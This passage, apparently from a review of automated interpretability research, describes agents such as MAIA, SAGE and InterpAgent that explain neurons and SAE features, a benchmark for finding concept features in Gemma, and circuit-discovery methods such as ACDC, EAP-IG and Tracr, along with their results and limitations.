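MAIA examined 50 neurons this way and kept 22. A simple classifier using only those 22 was right on 83.7% of test pictures in which the pairings of breed and background had changed, compared with 73.1% for the original network. A standard statistical method that chose 22 neurons from the same skewed data reached 75.7%. The same method reached 86.5% when given a small set of pictures without the skew, so MAIA's experiments recovered most of the accuracy lost by not having those pictures.

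To check descriptions against a ground truth, the researchers also built 85 synthetic neurons from an object detector. Some responded to one concept, some to either of two, and some to one concept only when another was present, such as a dog with a leash. Human judges saw the true label and two competing descriptions, and picked the better match. They preferred MAIA's description to that of MILAN, an older single-pass system, 73% of the time, and to those of human experts using MAIA's tools 53% of the time. But they preferred the experts' descriptions to MILAN's 83% of the time, so the experts may still be slightly better than MAIA. The experts labelled only a quarter of the neurons, which makes the figures hard to compare. The synthetic neurons are easier to describe than many real ones, because the detector can't imitate a neuron that responds to edges or to the spoke pattern that flowers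 and bicycle wheels share.

MAIA's failures are the best-documented part of the work. It sometimes drew conclusions from pictures that didn't show what it had asked for, because its image tools made mistakes. The editor, for example, had trouble with unusual requests, such as replacing a person with a vase. In another case, MAIA generated an underwater scene that activated a neuron more strongly than any of the ImageNet pictures, then stopped experimenting and gave a description specific to that one image. The researchers call this confirmation bias, and they concluded that MAIA still needed a person to catch such mistakes.

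MAIA's instructions may have contributed, because they directed it to update its hypotheses only if the activations were higher than in previous experiments. But an agent should revise its hypothesis when the hypothesis predicts a high activation and the measured activation is low.

Later systems kept this basic design with some changes. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) let the agent reuse variables from earlier experiments and run on newer models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *AnyBottle* (2026) prompts the agent to run small experiments of one to three pictures or edits at a time and to conclude after 25 rounds.

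### SAGE: hypotheses with a status

Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, applied the loop to SAE features in language models, where the test inputs are sentences. They divided the work among four roles, all played by GPT-5. An explainer reads the ten texts with the highest activations and proposes four hypotheses, including at least one about what should not activate the feature. A designer writes a sentence to test each hypothesis. An analyser reads the activation and assigns one of four outcomes:

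- accept, if the activation matches the prediction
- reject, if repeated tests fail
- refine, if the hypothesis is partly right
- refute, which, despite its name, keeps the hypothesis and tries another sentence to find out why the prediction failed

A reviewer then looks for gaps in the evidence and can order more tests. Each hypothesis goes through the process separately, so several can survive if the feature has several meanings.

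Neuronpedia, a public website with labels for SAE features, described one feature of Alibaba's Qwen3-4B as responding to English negative contractions with "n't". The feature did not activate when SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", but it does respond to "can't". Another label, for a feature in Gemma 2 2B, mentioned locks in multithreaded code, where a lock stops two processes from changing the same data at once. SAGE confirmed that the feature responds to these locks in three programming languages and found that "He turned the lock on the door" did not activate it.

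The comparison of SAGE with Neuronpedia covered 120 features in three models, and both methods used GPT-5 and the same example texts. In one test, a language model wrote new sentences from the label alone, and a sentence counted as a success if it reached half the feature's highest known activation. Averaged over the models and layers, the success rate was 59% for SAGE's labels and 30% for Neuronpedia's. In the other test, a simulator predicted activations on unseen texts, and the average correlation with the real values was 0.71 for SAGE and 0.64 for Neuronpedia. SAGE's larger gain on the first test makes sense, since it also writes sentences to activate the feature in its own loop.

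### InterpAgent: seven scores and a search for features

The French feature in the previous section came from InterpAgent, which Marin-Llobet and Ferrando built. It has two loops, one that explains a given feature and one that finds features worth explaining.

In the explanation loop, the agent takes a hypothesis and writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that shouldn't. It runs all 24 through the target model and scores the hypothesis in seven ways:

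| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Detection | Whether a model judge can use the label to sort active from inactive prompts |
| Fuzzing | How often the judge agrees that highlighted tokens fit the label |
| "Surprisal" | How much better active prompts fit the label than inactive ones, as rated by the judge |
| Embedding | Whether the label's wording is closer to the active prompts |
| Coherence | The judge's rating of the label against the top examples |
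| p-value | How easily chance could explain the higher activations on active prompts |
| Cohen's d | The size of the difference in activation |

The last of these is

d = (ā⁺ − ā⁻) / s

where ā⁺ and ā⁻ are the average activations on the two sets of prompts and s is their pooled standard deviation. The agent ranks the competing hypotheses on each score, averages the ranks, looks at where the leader is weakest and writes a revision. Poor detection, for example, suggests that the label is too broad. The loop ends after a fixed number of rounds, or earlier if the same hypothesis stays on top and new controls turn up no counterexamples. If two hypotheses with different meanings do about equally well, the agent reports both. It did this for a Gemma 2 feature that might respond to code and equations or to the vocabulary of medical research.

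Averaging ranks can hide a bad failure. One revised label for the French feature ranked above the original label even though its d was −0.72, meaning that the prompts that should have activated the feature did so less than the controls. The fuzzing score can also penalise precise labels, because the highlighted tokens are chosen at random under the paper's definition, and a judge given a precise label should often answer "no".

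How often a revised label beat the original depended on which model did the revising. Among features of Gemma 2 models, the original ranked first 16.7% of the time with Claude 4 Sonnet, 20.8% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 36.6% with GPT-4o mini. If the five labels were unrelated, the original would rank first 20% of the time by chance. If the four revisions were near copies of one another, as they were for the French feature, that figure would be closer to half. The two stronger models may therefore have improved the labels, but comparing only the first and last labels would have been more informative. The Claude figure is also based on only 60 features.

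The discovery loop handles an earlier problem, that a researcher usually starts with a topic and doesn't know which of thousands of features to look at. It works in five steps:

1. Run a large set of prompts, such as sentences in several languages, through the target model and record every feature's activation on every prompt.
2. Compress each prompt's list of activations to the few hundred directions (at most) along which the prompts differ most.
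3. Link every prompt to its 15 nearest neighbours, and divide the resulting graph into groups with many links inside and few between them.
4. For each group and each feature, test whether the activations tend to be higher inside the group than outside, with a correction for running thousands of tests.
5. Keep the features with large and reliable differences, and ask a model judge which of them really fit the topic.

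With 10,000 prompts in 20 languages, the graph recovered the languages better than two standard clustering methods. It scored 0.315, against 0.130 and 0.118 for the others, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. With fewer prompts, 200 for each of 17 languages, the same settings produced 271 groups and a score of 0.024.

The later steps depend heavily on the judge. For five language families, the statistics yielded 8,353 candidate features, of which the judge kept 69. Those 69 were more active on text from the right family than on random text, but they had been selected by a similar criterion.

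A better test used a small transformer that OpenAI researchers had trained to have mostly zero weights, which makes its neurons easier to interpret. The researchers had found four neurons that help the model close quotation marks in Python code. The discovery loop found two of the four. It missed one of the others because that neuron is active for both single and double quotes and so doesn't distinguish between them. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando estimate that the manual analysis took about a day, and their pipeline took less than two minutes.

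### New experiments or more model calls

All of these agents use a language model far more than a single-pass system does. InterpAgent makes 13 calls per feature, compared with one for the baseline, and uses 23 times as many tokens. With GPT-4o mini, labelling a million features would cost about $6,000 instead of $200. An improvement could therefore come from the experiments, or just from giving the model more attempts and keeping the best one.

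*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how much extra language-model calls can help without new test inputs. The system starts with a long draft explanation of a neuron, splits it into separate conditions, groups similar ones and then rewrites one explanation per group. In each of up to five rounds, GPT-4o writes eight versions and the system keeps the one that best predicts previously recorded activations. Across three models, rewriting raised the average correlation from 0.47 to 0.55. SAGE's gain on unseen texts was about the same size, but SAGE labelled SAE features rather than neurons, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable.

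NeuronScope also shows the limits of explaining neurons without experiments. For one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, it lists three meanings: the token "Rolla" (a town in Missouri), towns known for an institution, and any town in the world in any language. The third includes the other two. Testing the neuron on a few sentences about Japanese or Brazilian towns would settle which is right, but the system can't run that test.

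*FIND* comes closest to isolating the effect of experiments, because it let the same models use fixed examples, experiments, or both. The examples were ten inputs per function, two of them related to the concept. The table gives the share of descriptions that passed the three-option test.

| Model and type of function | Examples only | Experiments only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, concepts | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
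| GPT-4, factual relations | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| GPT-3.5, concepts | 0.81 | 0.39 | 0.88 |
| GPT-3.5, factual relations | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.68 |
| Llama 2 70B, factual relations | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.46 |

Experiments worked less well than good examples when the task was to identify a concept, because two related words are almost enough to reveal it. Experiments helped GPT-4 most with factual relations, some of which have a hidden exception. If a function fails for South American countries, for instance, examples that include none of them can't reveal it. The weaker models gained little from experiments, presumably because they chose worse tests or learned less from the results.

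MAIA's results on real neurons are similarly uneven. The test measures how active a neuron is on new images that fit MAIA's description of it. For neurons in CLIP, a model that matches images with text, activation averaged 2.34 when MAIA based its descriptions only on dataset images and 3.62 when it used only generated images. For ResNet-152, a standard image classifier, the figures were nearly identical, at 3.53 and 3.56. On average, MAIA did best when it used both kinds of image.

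A larger budget clearly helps when the agent can spend it on further experiments. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, gave Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, a ready-made set of tools for explaining features of Gemma 2 2B. One of their scores combines two rates:

S = 2 · Act · Bnd / (Act + Bnd)

Act is the share of prompts matching the label that activate the feature, and Bnd is the share of near misses that leave it inactive, so an overly broad label scores badly. With a limited budget, Claude Code used 3.1 million tokens per feature and scored 84%. Without a limit, it used 13.3 million and scored 94%, though on only 25 features. The researchers' own agent, DAFI, scored 91% with 0.76 million tokens per feature on 100 features. SAGE used about as many tokens as DAFI and scored 78%. DAFI had an advantage in that comparison because its loop uses the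 same score as feedback and keeps its best round. Even so, the choice of experiments seems to matter at least as much as the number of tokens.

No comparison gives a single-pass system the same budget as an agent, for instance by letting it write 13 labels from the same texts and keeping the one that performs best on new texts. Haklay and colleagues found that an agent did no better than a single pass on circuits.

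Experiments are most clearly useful when they reveal information that the example texts don't contain. DAFI also steers the target model with each feature and records which tokens become more likely. One feature is active on text about tourism, but turning it up promotes the names of particular destinations, such as Malibu and Kauai. Another is active on the word "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry", though the researchers couldn't establish why. Of 215 features for which DAFI had good descriptions of both what activated them and what they promoted, 71% promoted something different from what activated them.

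## Finding the feature that stands for a given concept

Most of the agents described so far start with a feature and work out what it means. InterpAgent's discovery loop instead starts with a concept and looks for its features, but for most concepts Marin-Llobet and Ferrando had no reference answer to check its choices against. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) built a test with a reference answer for every concept and ran ten agents on it.

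### One feature out of 131,072

In each of 20 tasks, an agent receives a concept and must submit the feature in an SAE's dictionary that best represents it. The target model is Gemma-2-9B-IT, an instruction-tuned model. The SAEs come from Gemma Scope, Google's public collection, and decompose the residual stream at layer 9 or layer 20 of the model's 42 layers. Six of the concepts are languages. The others include cats, gardening advice, job postings, clinical symptoms and weather forecasts, and three of them appear at both layers.

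The agent has a single tool. In each call, the agent submits up to 64 texts that it has written and requests either the most active features on each text or the activity of specific candidate features. The tool returns activations and ranks, where rank 1 is the most active feature in the whole dictionary. The agent can call the tool any number of times for up to an hour.

To find a feature that stands for Portuguese, an agent might start with a few passages in the language. Many of the features active on them will respond to something else, such as the topic or any Romance language, so the agent also needs texts that differ in one respect. A Spanish translation has the same topic in a different language, and an English paragraph about Lisbon is still related to Portugal but contains no Portuguese. A good candidate is active on the Portuguese passages and inactive, or nearly so, on the others.

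Tan and colleagues then test the submitted feature on 20 texts that the agent never saw: eight that express the concept, eight near misses and four on unrelated subjects. They compare it with an "expert" feature chosen in advance. The expert feature for cats is a ready-made steering example from Neuronpedia. For each of the other 19 tasks, they used 12 texts to search for candidate features, then checked the candidates on the same 20 texts later used to score the agents. This gave those 19 expert features an advantage.

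### The three scores

The rank score compares how prominent the two features are when the model reads the concept. On each of the eight positive texts, the software averages a feature's three highest token activations and ranks it against the rest of the dictionary. With r_F for the submitted feature's mean rank and r_E for the expert feature's,

rank score = 100 · 2r_E / (r_F + r_E)

Equal ranks give 100, and a feature far more prominent than the expert's could approach 200.

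Selectivity measures how well the feature separates the eight positive texts from the 12 controls:

selectivity = 100 · max(0, 2 · AUROC − 1)

There are 96 possible pairs of a positive text and a control. The AUROC is the share of these pairs in which the positive text has the higher activation, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and a score of 0.

For steering, Gemma answers 20 instructions, such as "Introduce yourself in two sentences", three times each: normally, with the feature's direction added, and with a random direction of the same length added. GPT-4o rates from 0 to 4 how strongly the concept shows in each answer. With T for the average rating,

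steering = 100 · max(0, (T_F − max(T_base, T_random)) / 4)

The overall score is the plain average of the three.

For Portuguese, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol submitted a feature that separated the texts perfectly, for a selectivity of 100. Its average steering rating was 3.55 and the controls got 0, so it scored 88.75 on steering, slightly above the expert feature's 85. Its mean rank was 642.6, however, about 49 times the expert feature's 13:

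rank score = 100 · (2 × 13) / (642.6 + 13) ≈ 3.97

The overall score was (3.97 + 100 + 88.75) / 3 ≈ 64.2, compared with 95 for the expert feature. Yet a feature at rank 643 is in the top half per cent of the dictionary.

An inactive feature does much worse, because it gets the last rank, 131,072. A feature that is inactive on two of the eight texts has a mean rank of at least 32,768, whatever its ranks on the other six. Claude Opus 5 submitted such a feature for Portuguese and got a rank score of 0.08. The feature's activations were in the right order in 68 of the 96 pairs, for a selectivity of 41.7.

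Averaging three tokens does prevent a single high activation from ranking a control sentence above a genuine Portuguese one. One control is an English sentence that lists Portuguese words such as "fado" and "obrigado". Sol's feature reached an activation of 5.56 on one token of this control, while its peak on a genuine Portuguese sentence was 2.96. The three-token averages were 1.85 for the control and 2.60 for the Portuguese sentence.

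### Results for ten agents

Each agent attempted every task three times. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna ran in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the others ran in Cursor, a commercial code editor, so each score reflects both the model and its harness.

| Agent | Overall | Rank | Selectivity | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert features | 85.56 | 100.00 | 98.92 | 57.75 |
| Kimi K3 | 65.82 | 74.30 | 92.91 | 30.26 |
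| Claude Opus 5 | 65.41 | 75.35 | 91.89 | 28.99 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.04 | 73.45 | 92.01 | 29.66 |
| Grok 4.6 | 62.93 | 67.21 | 90.11 | 31.47 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.57 | 70.25 | 90.90 | 26.55 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59.57 | 69.49 | 86.78 | 22.43 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.28 | 51.65 | 90.03 | 30.16 |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.34 | 55.63 | 84.19 | 23.19 |
| GLM-5.2 | 52.27 | 47.66 | 84.85 | 24.28 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.27 | 46.92 | 83.36 | 20.54 |

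The top three are effectively tied, since less than a point separates them and the scores of Kimi K3 and Claude Sonnet 5 varied by about two points between runs. The four models with comparable scores on a general capability index rank in nearly the same order on both tests.

All ten agents were good at finding features that respond to the right texts. The best selectivity was 92.91, only six points below the expert features' 98.92, and part of that gap arises because the expert features were chosen using the test texts. Kimi K3 trailed the expert features by much more on rank (about 26 points) and steering (about 27).

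The agents were not very consistent. They submitted the same feature in all three runs for only 20 to 55% of tasks, depending on the agent. In one round of the Portuguese task, the ten agents submitted six different features between them, and only Kimi K3 submitted the expert feature.

### How the agents searched

More searching didn't reliably lead to better choices. Kimi K3 came first overall with about five requests per task, while Gemini 3.8 Flash made about 21 and came sixth. Claude Opus 5 compared 80 candidates per task on 78 texts. GPT-5.6 Sol compared only 20 candidates but used 115 texts.

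Sol's search for a Portuguese feature shows how the extra texts can help. Sol first requested the 80 most active features on each of eight Portuguese passages, but none of those lists included the feature it eventually submitted. When it requested the top 500, that feature appeared in the lists for nine of 12 Portuguese texts. Another candidate had a much higher activation on a passage about Sunday mornings, 33.83 against 7.04, but none on a request to book a restaurant table, where Sol's candidate reached 6.62. Finally, Sol tested whether its candidate responded to single words. The activation rose from 1.01 on "Obrigado" to 8.48 as Sol extended the word into a long sentence, but was only 2.58 on a list of Portuguese words.

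Claude Opus 5 ran a similar test in the cat task. One candidate had an activation of 32.92 on a sentence about a cat on a windowsill, slightly higher than the expert feature's. But it reached 44.00 on "Copycat killer" and 24.54 on "Catalytic converter", where the expert feature was almost or completely inactive. Opus 5 concluded that the candidate detected the letters "cat", so it rejected the candidate and submitted the expert feature.

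Rejecting the feature was right, but the explanation is probably wrong. During its Portuguese search, Kimi K3 found the same feature number at the same layer, with an activation of 35.33 on an English text about buying fruit at a market and 39.75 on the Spanish version. Neither text contains the letters "cat", so the feature must respond to something broader. A control text with neither cats nor the letters "cat" could have revealed this. An agent can reject a bad candidate without understanding what it responds to, and the benchmark checks only which feature the agent chooses.

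### Misread measurements

In several cases an agent designed the right experiment and then ignored the result. When testing the Portuguese feature that scored so badly, Opus 5 wrote the same passage about a bakery in three languages. The feature's activation was 3.81 on the Portuguese version, 1.19 on the Spanish and 4.50 on the English. The higher activation on English was enough to rule the feature out, but Opus 5 submitted it anyway.

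GLM-5.2 made a subtler mistake when looking for a feature for clinical symptoms. It correctly rejected three candidates. One responded to anything medical, another to a headache but not to a sore throat, and a third more strongly to a customer's complaint about a damaged product than to real symptoms. It also wrote a patient history with no symptoms, about a married accountant who doesn't smoke, and its preferred candidate had an activation of 70.25 on this text. GLM-5.2 called the response negligible in its report and submitted the feature, which seems to respond partly to the format of a medical record. With that feature turned up, Gemma introduced itself as a 32-year-old man with high blood pressure and diabetes.

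For real estate listings, Sol and Grok 4.6 rejected a feature because it was also active on advertisements for things other than housing, and chose a narrower one. Kimi K3 chose the broader feature because it covered listings better. On the benchmark's texts, the broader feature was more selective, with an AUROC of 1.000 against 0.917 for the narrower one. It also had a slightly higher steering score, but that score does not penalise broken answers, and the judge rated 52.5% of its steered answers as broken, compared with 32.5% for the narrower feature.

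### Whether agents are bad at causal validation

The largest gap between the agents and the expert features is in steering, where the best agent scored 31.47 and the expert features scored 57.75. Tan and colleagues take this to mean that agents "lag in causal validation".

The agents couldn't test a feature's causal effects, though, because their tool returned only activations and ranks. The appendix on the experimental set-up lists only one other resource, a workspace for files, and network access was off. Steering took place after an agent had submitted its feature. The score therefore measures how well a feature steers when an agent has chosen it by its activations, not how well the agent would have run or interpreted a steering experiment.

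Such an experiment might have helped considerably. Claude Opus 5 submitted the expert feature in 25 of its 60 runs. In another 27 it tested that feature directly but chose a different one, and in five more the feature appeared in its search results. Opus 5 therefore found the expert feature in 57 of 60 runs, and usually had to choose between it and features that steered much worse. By a rough calculation, the runs in which it submitted the expert feature supplied about three quarters of its total steering score. Counting only the best of Grok 4.6's three attempts at each task would raise its average from 31.47 to 46.00, closing over half the gap. This estimate is optimistic because it uses the final scores to pick the best attempt, but a steering tool would let a model choose between three candidates.

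In the DAFI results, most features promoted something other than what activated them, which also suggests that activations are a poor guide to steering. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) amplified each feature once on the neutral prompt "In my experience,". They gave it an output score based on how much more likely this made the words that the logit lens associates with the feature. Few features with high output scores were activated by those words. In the first half of Gemma 2's layers, where both of the benchmark's layers lie, most features had almost no effect on the output. Removing features with low output scores raised steering performance at layer 20 from 0.29 to 0.55 out of 2. The test needs only one pass through the model per feature, so an agent could easily have run it on its shortlist.

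The missing tool can't explain the whole gap, though, because Tan and colleagues report that they also chose 19 of the 20 expert features by activations, and those features steered better. The round of Portuguese submissions suggests one reason. The table shows the activations on the eight Portuguese test texts alongside the steering scores.

| Submitted by | Portuguese texts on which the feature is inactive | Steering |
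|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (the expert feature) | 0 | 85.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 88.75 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 84.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Grok 4.6, GPT-5.6 Luna | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5, GLM-5.2 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3 | 0 |

Every feature that was active on all eight texts made Gemma write Portuguese, and every feature that was inactive on at least one had no effect. This result covers only one concept and six features, but seven of the ten agents could have discovered the problem by testing their candidate on more Portuguese sentences.

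Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, support this more broadly. They matched SAE features in Gemma-2-9B-IT to the tags users had put on online forum posts, mainly by how often each feature was active on posts with a given tag. The selected features steered the model about as well as LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, and dropping a filter based on Arad's output score made little difference. But they kept only the 50 best feature-tag matches, whereas an agent in the benchmark must find a feature for whatever concept it is given. They also had far more labelled text than the agents wrote. With enough varied examples, activations seem to predict steering fairly well. The agents did poorly partly because they tested too few texts or misread them, and partly because they couldn't try out the features.

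### Unequal steering strengths

The size of the gap also depends on how hard each feature was pushed. Tan and colleagues fixed a strength for each expert feature beforehand. For any other feature, they chose one as follows:

1. Try five strengths, from half to one and a half times the expert feature's, on five practice prompts.
2. Discard any strength at which one of the five answers is broken or repetitive.
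3. Of those left, take the strength that most often produces keywords for the concept, and the weakest if several are tied.
4. If no strength passes, repeat with much weaker ones, from 6 to 38% of the expert feature's.

This procedure helps the agents' features by adjusting the strength to each one, but it can also hold them back. Unlike the expert features, they had to pass the check for broken answers here, and because the steering score ignores damage, a stronger push can earn more points. The Portuguese feature that Sonnet 5, Grok and Luna chose scored zero at a strength of 80, half that of the expert feature. The procedure may have picked 80 because stronger pushes failed the check, or because no strength produced any Portuguese, in which case it picks the weakest. We can't tell from this score what the feature would do at 160.

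The fixed strengths may also have harmed some expert features. On real estate, the expert feature scored 39.4 on steering, against 90.0 and 94.4 for the two features that the agents argued over. Its answers averaged 0.5 out of 4 for carrying out the user's instruction, compared with 1.1 for the other two, so the fixed strength may have been too high. The unequal treatment makes the 26-point gap uncertain, and it is unclear which side benefits overall. Setting the strengths of all features by the same procedure would remedy this.

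The check for broken answers was not very effective either. On the 13 tasks where every agent departed from the expert feature at least once, the judge later rated 21 to 32% of the answers as broken, depending on the agent. Five practice prompts are too few to prevent this, because a feature that ruins a quarter of all answers still has a 24% chance of passing at any one strength, and agents try several strengths. Automatic checks can also miss the damage. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) describes experiments on smaller models where, at some settings, detectors for loops and odd lengths reported no broken text, although the variety of words had fallen to a third of its normal level.

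They also found that a stronger push can change what a feature does. One feature in the small model Qwen3-1.7B appears to stand for disclaimers about being an AI. The model normally includes these in 87.5% of its answers about itself. At a moderate strength, it replaced them with musings in the style of a philosopher, though only some answers were fully coherent. At twice that strength, the disclaimers disappeared entirely. Testing each feature at only one strength can miss such changes, both for the expert features and for the agents'.

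### One judge and one reference feature

All the steering ratings come from GPT-4o, which rated each set of answers twice, in different orders. Rating twice doesn't remove a consistent bias, and the Portuguese ratings appear to have one. The judge was supposed to rate the amount of Portuguese separately from the quality of the answer, but for Sol's feature the two ratings were identical on 19 of the 20 instructions. Its explanation of a web request was entirely in Portuguese, yet got 2.5 out of 4 for Portuguese and 2.5 for quality. The expert feature's answer to a multiplication problem was also in Portuguese, and got 2 for Portuguese and 1 for quality. If poor quality lowered the judge's ratings for the concept, the steering scores contain a hidden penalty of unknown size for clumsy answers. Jørgensen and Hansen report a similar problem in another steering benchmark, where a language-model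 judge sometimes gave zero for the concept to texts that plainly contained it.

The expert features are also less authoritative than their name suggests. In Sol's tests, the Portuguese one activated at 33.67 on an English paragraph about the Portuguese language, higher than on any of the eight Portuguese test texts. Claude Opus 4.8 measured 45.58 on a French passage about Brazil. The expert feature therefore responds to text about Portuguese or Brazil as well as text in Portuguese, and an agent that rejected it for this reason made a defensible choice. Its perfect selectivity depends on which controls the benchmark contains. If Sol's English paragraph were added as a 13th control, the expert feature's AUROC would drop to 96 out of 104 pairs and its selectivity to 84.6. Sol's feature is inactive on that paragraph, so its selectivity would stay at 100.

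The expert feature for tax filing at layer 9 barely responds to a text about Form 4868, which American taxpayers use to request more time to file. A rival feature that Claude Opus 5 tested had an activation of 46.75 on the same text.

Dictionaries often contain several features for one concept, which Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, attribute to feature splitting, where an SAE divides a concept among similar features. They steered Gemma 2 2B with the 100 features whose activations best separated two kinds of text. They then replaced the lower half of the list with random picks from ranks 50 to 150, and some of the 32 resulting sets steered better than the original. So a low rank is weak evidence that a feature is wrong for steering.

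The rank score, which makes up a third of the total, nevertheless uses the expert feature as the reference. If Sol's Portuguese feature had been the reference, it would have scored 100 on rank and 96.3 overall instead of 64.2.

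## Explaining what each part of a circuit does

The parts of a circuit depend on one another, so an explanation has to cover what each part receives, how it processes that input and what it passes on. An agent describing a feature, by contrast, can do so without looking at the rest of the network. Researchers have to find a circuit's parts before explaining them, and software already automates most of that search.

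### Finding the parts

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers found circuits by hand. They chose a task, decided how finely to divide the network, then patched its connections to find the ones that mattered for the task. The paper's algorithm, ACDC, automates the last step. It treats the model as a graph in which every component has an edge to every later one, which gives GPT-2 Small about 32,000 edges.

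ACDC starts at the output, works back towards the input and does the following for each edge:

1. Patch the edge from a corrupted prompt, a similar prompt on which the task doesn't arise.
2. Measure how much further this moves the predictions from those of the full model.
3. Remove the edge for good if the change is below a threshold τ. Otherwise restore it.

With G for the full model and H for what is left of it, ACDC removes edge e if

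D(G, H without e) − D(G, H) < τ

where D is the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.

In one test, GPT-2 Small had to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number greater than 17. ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. ACDC was less reliable on other tasks. It tended to miss "negative" heads, which lower the score of the right answer, and its results depended heavily on the threshold, the corrupted prompts and the choice of metric.

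ACDC also has to run the model once for every edge. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced these runs with an estimate:

score(e) = (e_corrupt − e_clean)ᵀ · ∂L/∂e

Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores each edge by multiplying the change in the activation along it by the gradient, which measures how a tiny change in that activation affects the task score L. Two ordinary runs of the network and one gradient calculation are enough to score every edge. EAP recovered known circuits better than ACDC overall, which is surprising because its estimates accounted for only 27% of the variation in the true patching effects on one task.

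The estimate fails when the gradient is zero. Suppose a logit rises in step with an activation until the activation reaches 1, then stays flat. If the activation is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, patching lowers the logit by 1. But the slope at 2 is zero, so EAP gives the edge no importance. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) fixed this with EAP-IG (for "integrated gradients"), which averages the gradient over several steps between the two prompts, usually five. In the example, the steps might fall at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The slope is 1 at the first two and 0 at the other three, so the average is 0.4. Multiplying this by the change of 2 gives 0.8, close to the true effect of 1.

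### Scoring a located circuit

A circuit can share most of its components with one that people found and still fail to reproduce the model's behaviour, as Hanna and colleagues showed for EAP. Researchers therefore also measure faithfulness, which is how well the circuit does the task when they patch everything outside it. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define it as

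f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the gap between the logits of the right and wrong answers. N is the full model, C is the circuit with the rest of the model patched, and ∅ is the model with everything patched. If m is 4 for N, 3 for C and 0 for ∅, the faithfulness is 3/4. A circuit that leaves out the negative heads might have a gap of 5, which gives a faithfulness of 1.25.

MIB has two scores because whether 1.25 is good depends on the purpose. Both come from plotting f against circuit size, from 0.1% of the edges up to all of them. CPR is the area under the curve, and it rewards circuits that outperform the full model. CMD is the area between the curve and the line f = 1, so it penalises any departure from the full model's behaviour, and lower is better.

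EAP-IG did best on average across four models and four kinds of task. On the IOI task in GPT-2, it had a CMD of 0.03, compared with 0.75 for random circuits. Exact patching of every edge, which EAP-IG approximates, scored 0.02 on that task in GPT-2 but 0.49 in a small Qwen model. One reason for the worse score may be that exact patching tests each edge alone, which can miss edges that matter only in combination. It also ran on fewer examples because it is slow.

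MIB includes one model trained to contain a known circuit. The best method ranked an edge in that circuit above one outside it 81% of the time. Exact patching did so only 28% of the time, which is worse than random scores.

Later methods have raised the scores further. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports gains from averaging several methods and from dropping edges whose effect changes sign between samples. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) accounts for interactions between components. Its circuits reached a total CMD score of 9.1 across MIB's 12 pairs of model and task, on a scale where a perfect total is 12. Circuits from *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), which learns its importance scores by training, reached 1.0. Matryoshka attribution had the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits exceeded the full model's performance.

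### Labels for groups of features

All these methods output a list of locations, such as "the MLP in layer 0 and head 2 in layer 1". The way to explain such a list with the least compute is to give it to a language model in a single pass. Researchers have tried this on attribution graphs, which show the features or neurons that contributed to one output. A graph can contain hundreds of these features or neurons, and a person may need an hour or two to sort them into meaningful groups.

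In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used GPT-5 mini to label each feature of Gemma 2 2B from example texts and then group the labels. This cost 3 to 61 cents per graph. Prompts such as "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" require an intermediate step, in this case "Texas", to reach the answer "Austin". The system found a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts. Suppressing that group made the right answer less likely, so the group played a causal role.

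Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, grouped the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B by which input words drove them and which output words they promoted. A simulator then used a label for each group to predict both. Its predictions correlated with the real values at an average of 0.78 for inputs and 0.65 for outputs with human labels, and 0.77 and 0.81 with machine labels. The machine labels had an advantage because the system wrote several for each group and kept the best-scoring one.

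Questions about capitals are an easy case because the groups stand for things with names and the grouping model has access to the question. When Patel and colleagues tried sums, the labels were too coarse to capture the structure that earlier researchers had found. A reader couldn't tell from a label like "numbers" that a component carries a digit. An agent probably has to run experiments to explain an operation, and researchers need circuits whose operations they already know in order to check its explanation.

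### Circuits built from programs

In *Tracr*, Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) obtained such circuits by starting from a short program and compiling it into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations match what a transformer can do. The compiler turns operations on one token at a time into MLP layers, and operations that collect information from several tokens into attention heads.

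A running example is a program that outputs, at every position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For the input c, x, a, the right output is 0, 1/2, 1/3. The compiled model computes this in two steps:

1. An MLP layer writes 1 at every x and 0 elsewhere, which gives 0, 1, 0.
2. An attention head in the next layer gives equal weight to the current token and all earlier ones, and averages these values. The averages are 0, 1/2 and 1/3.

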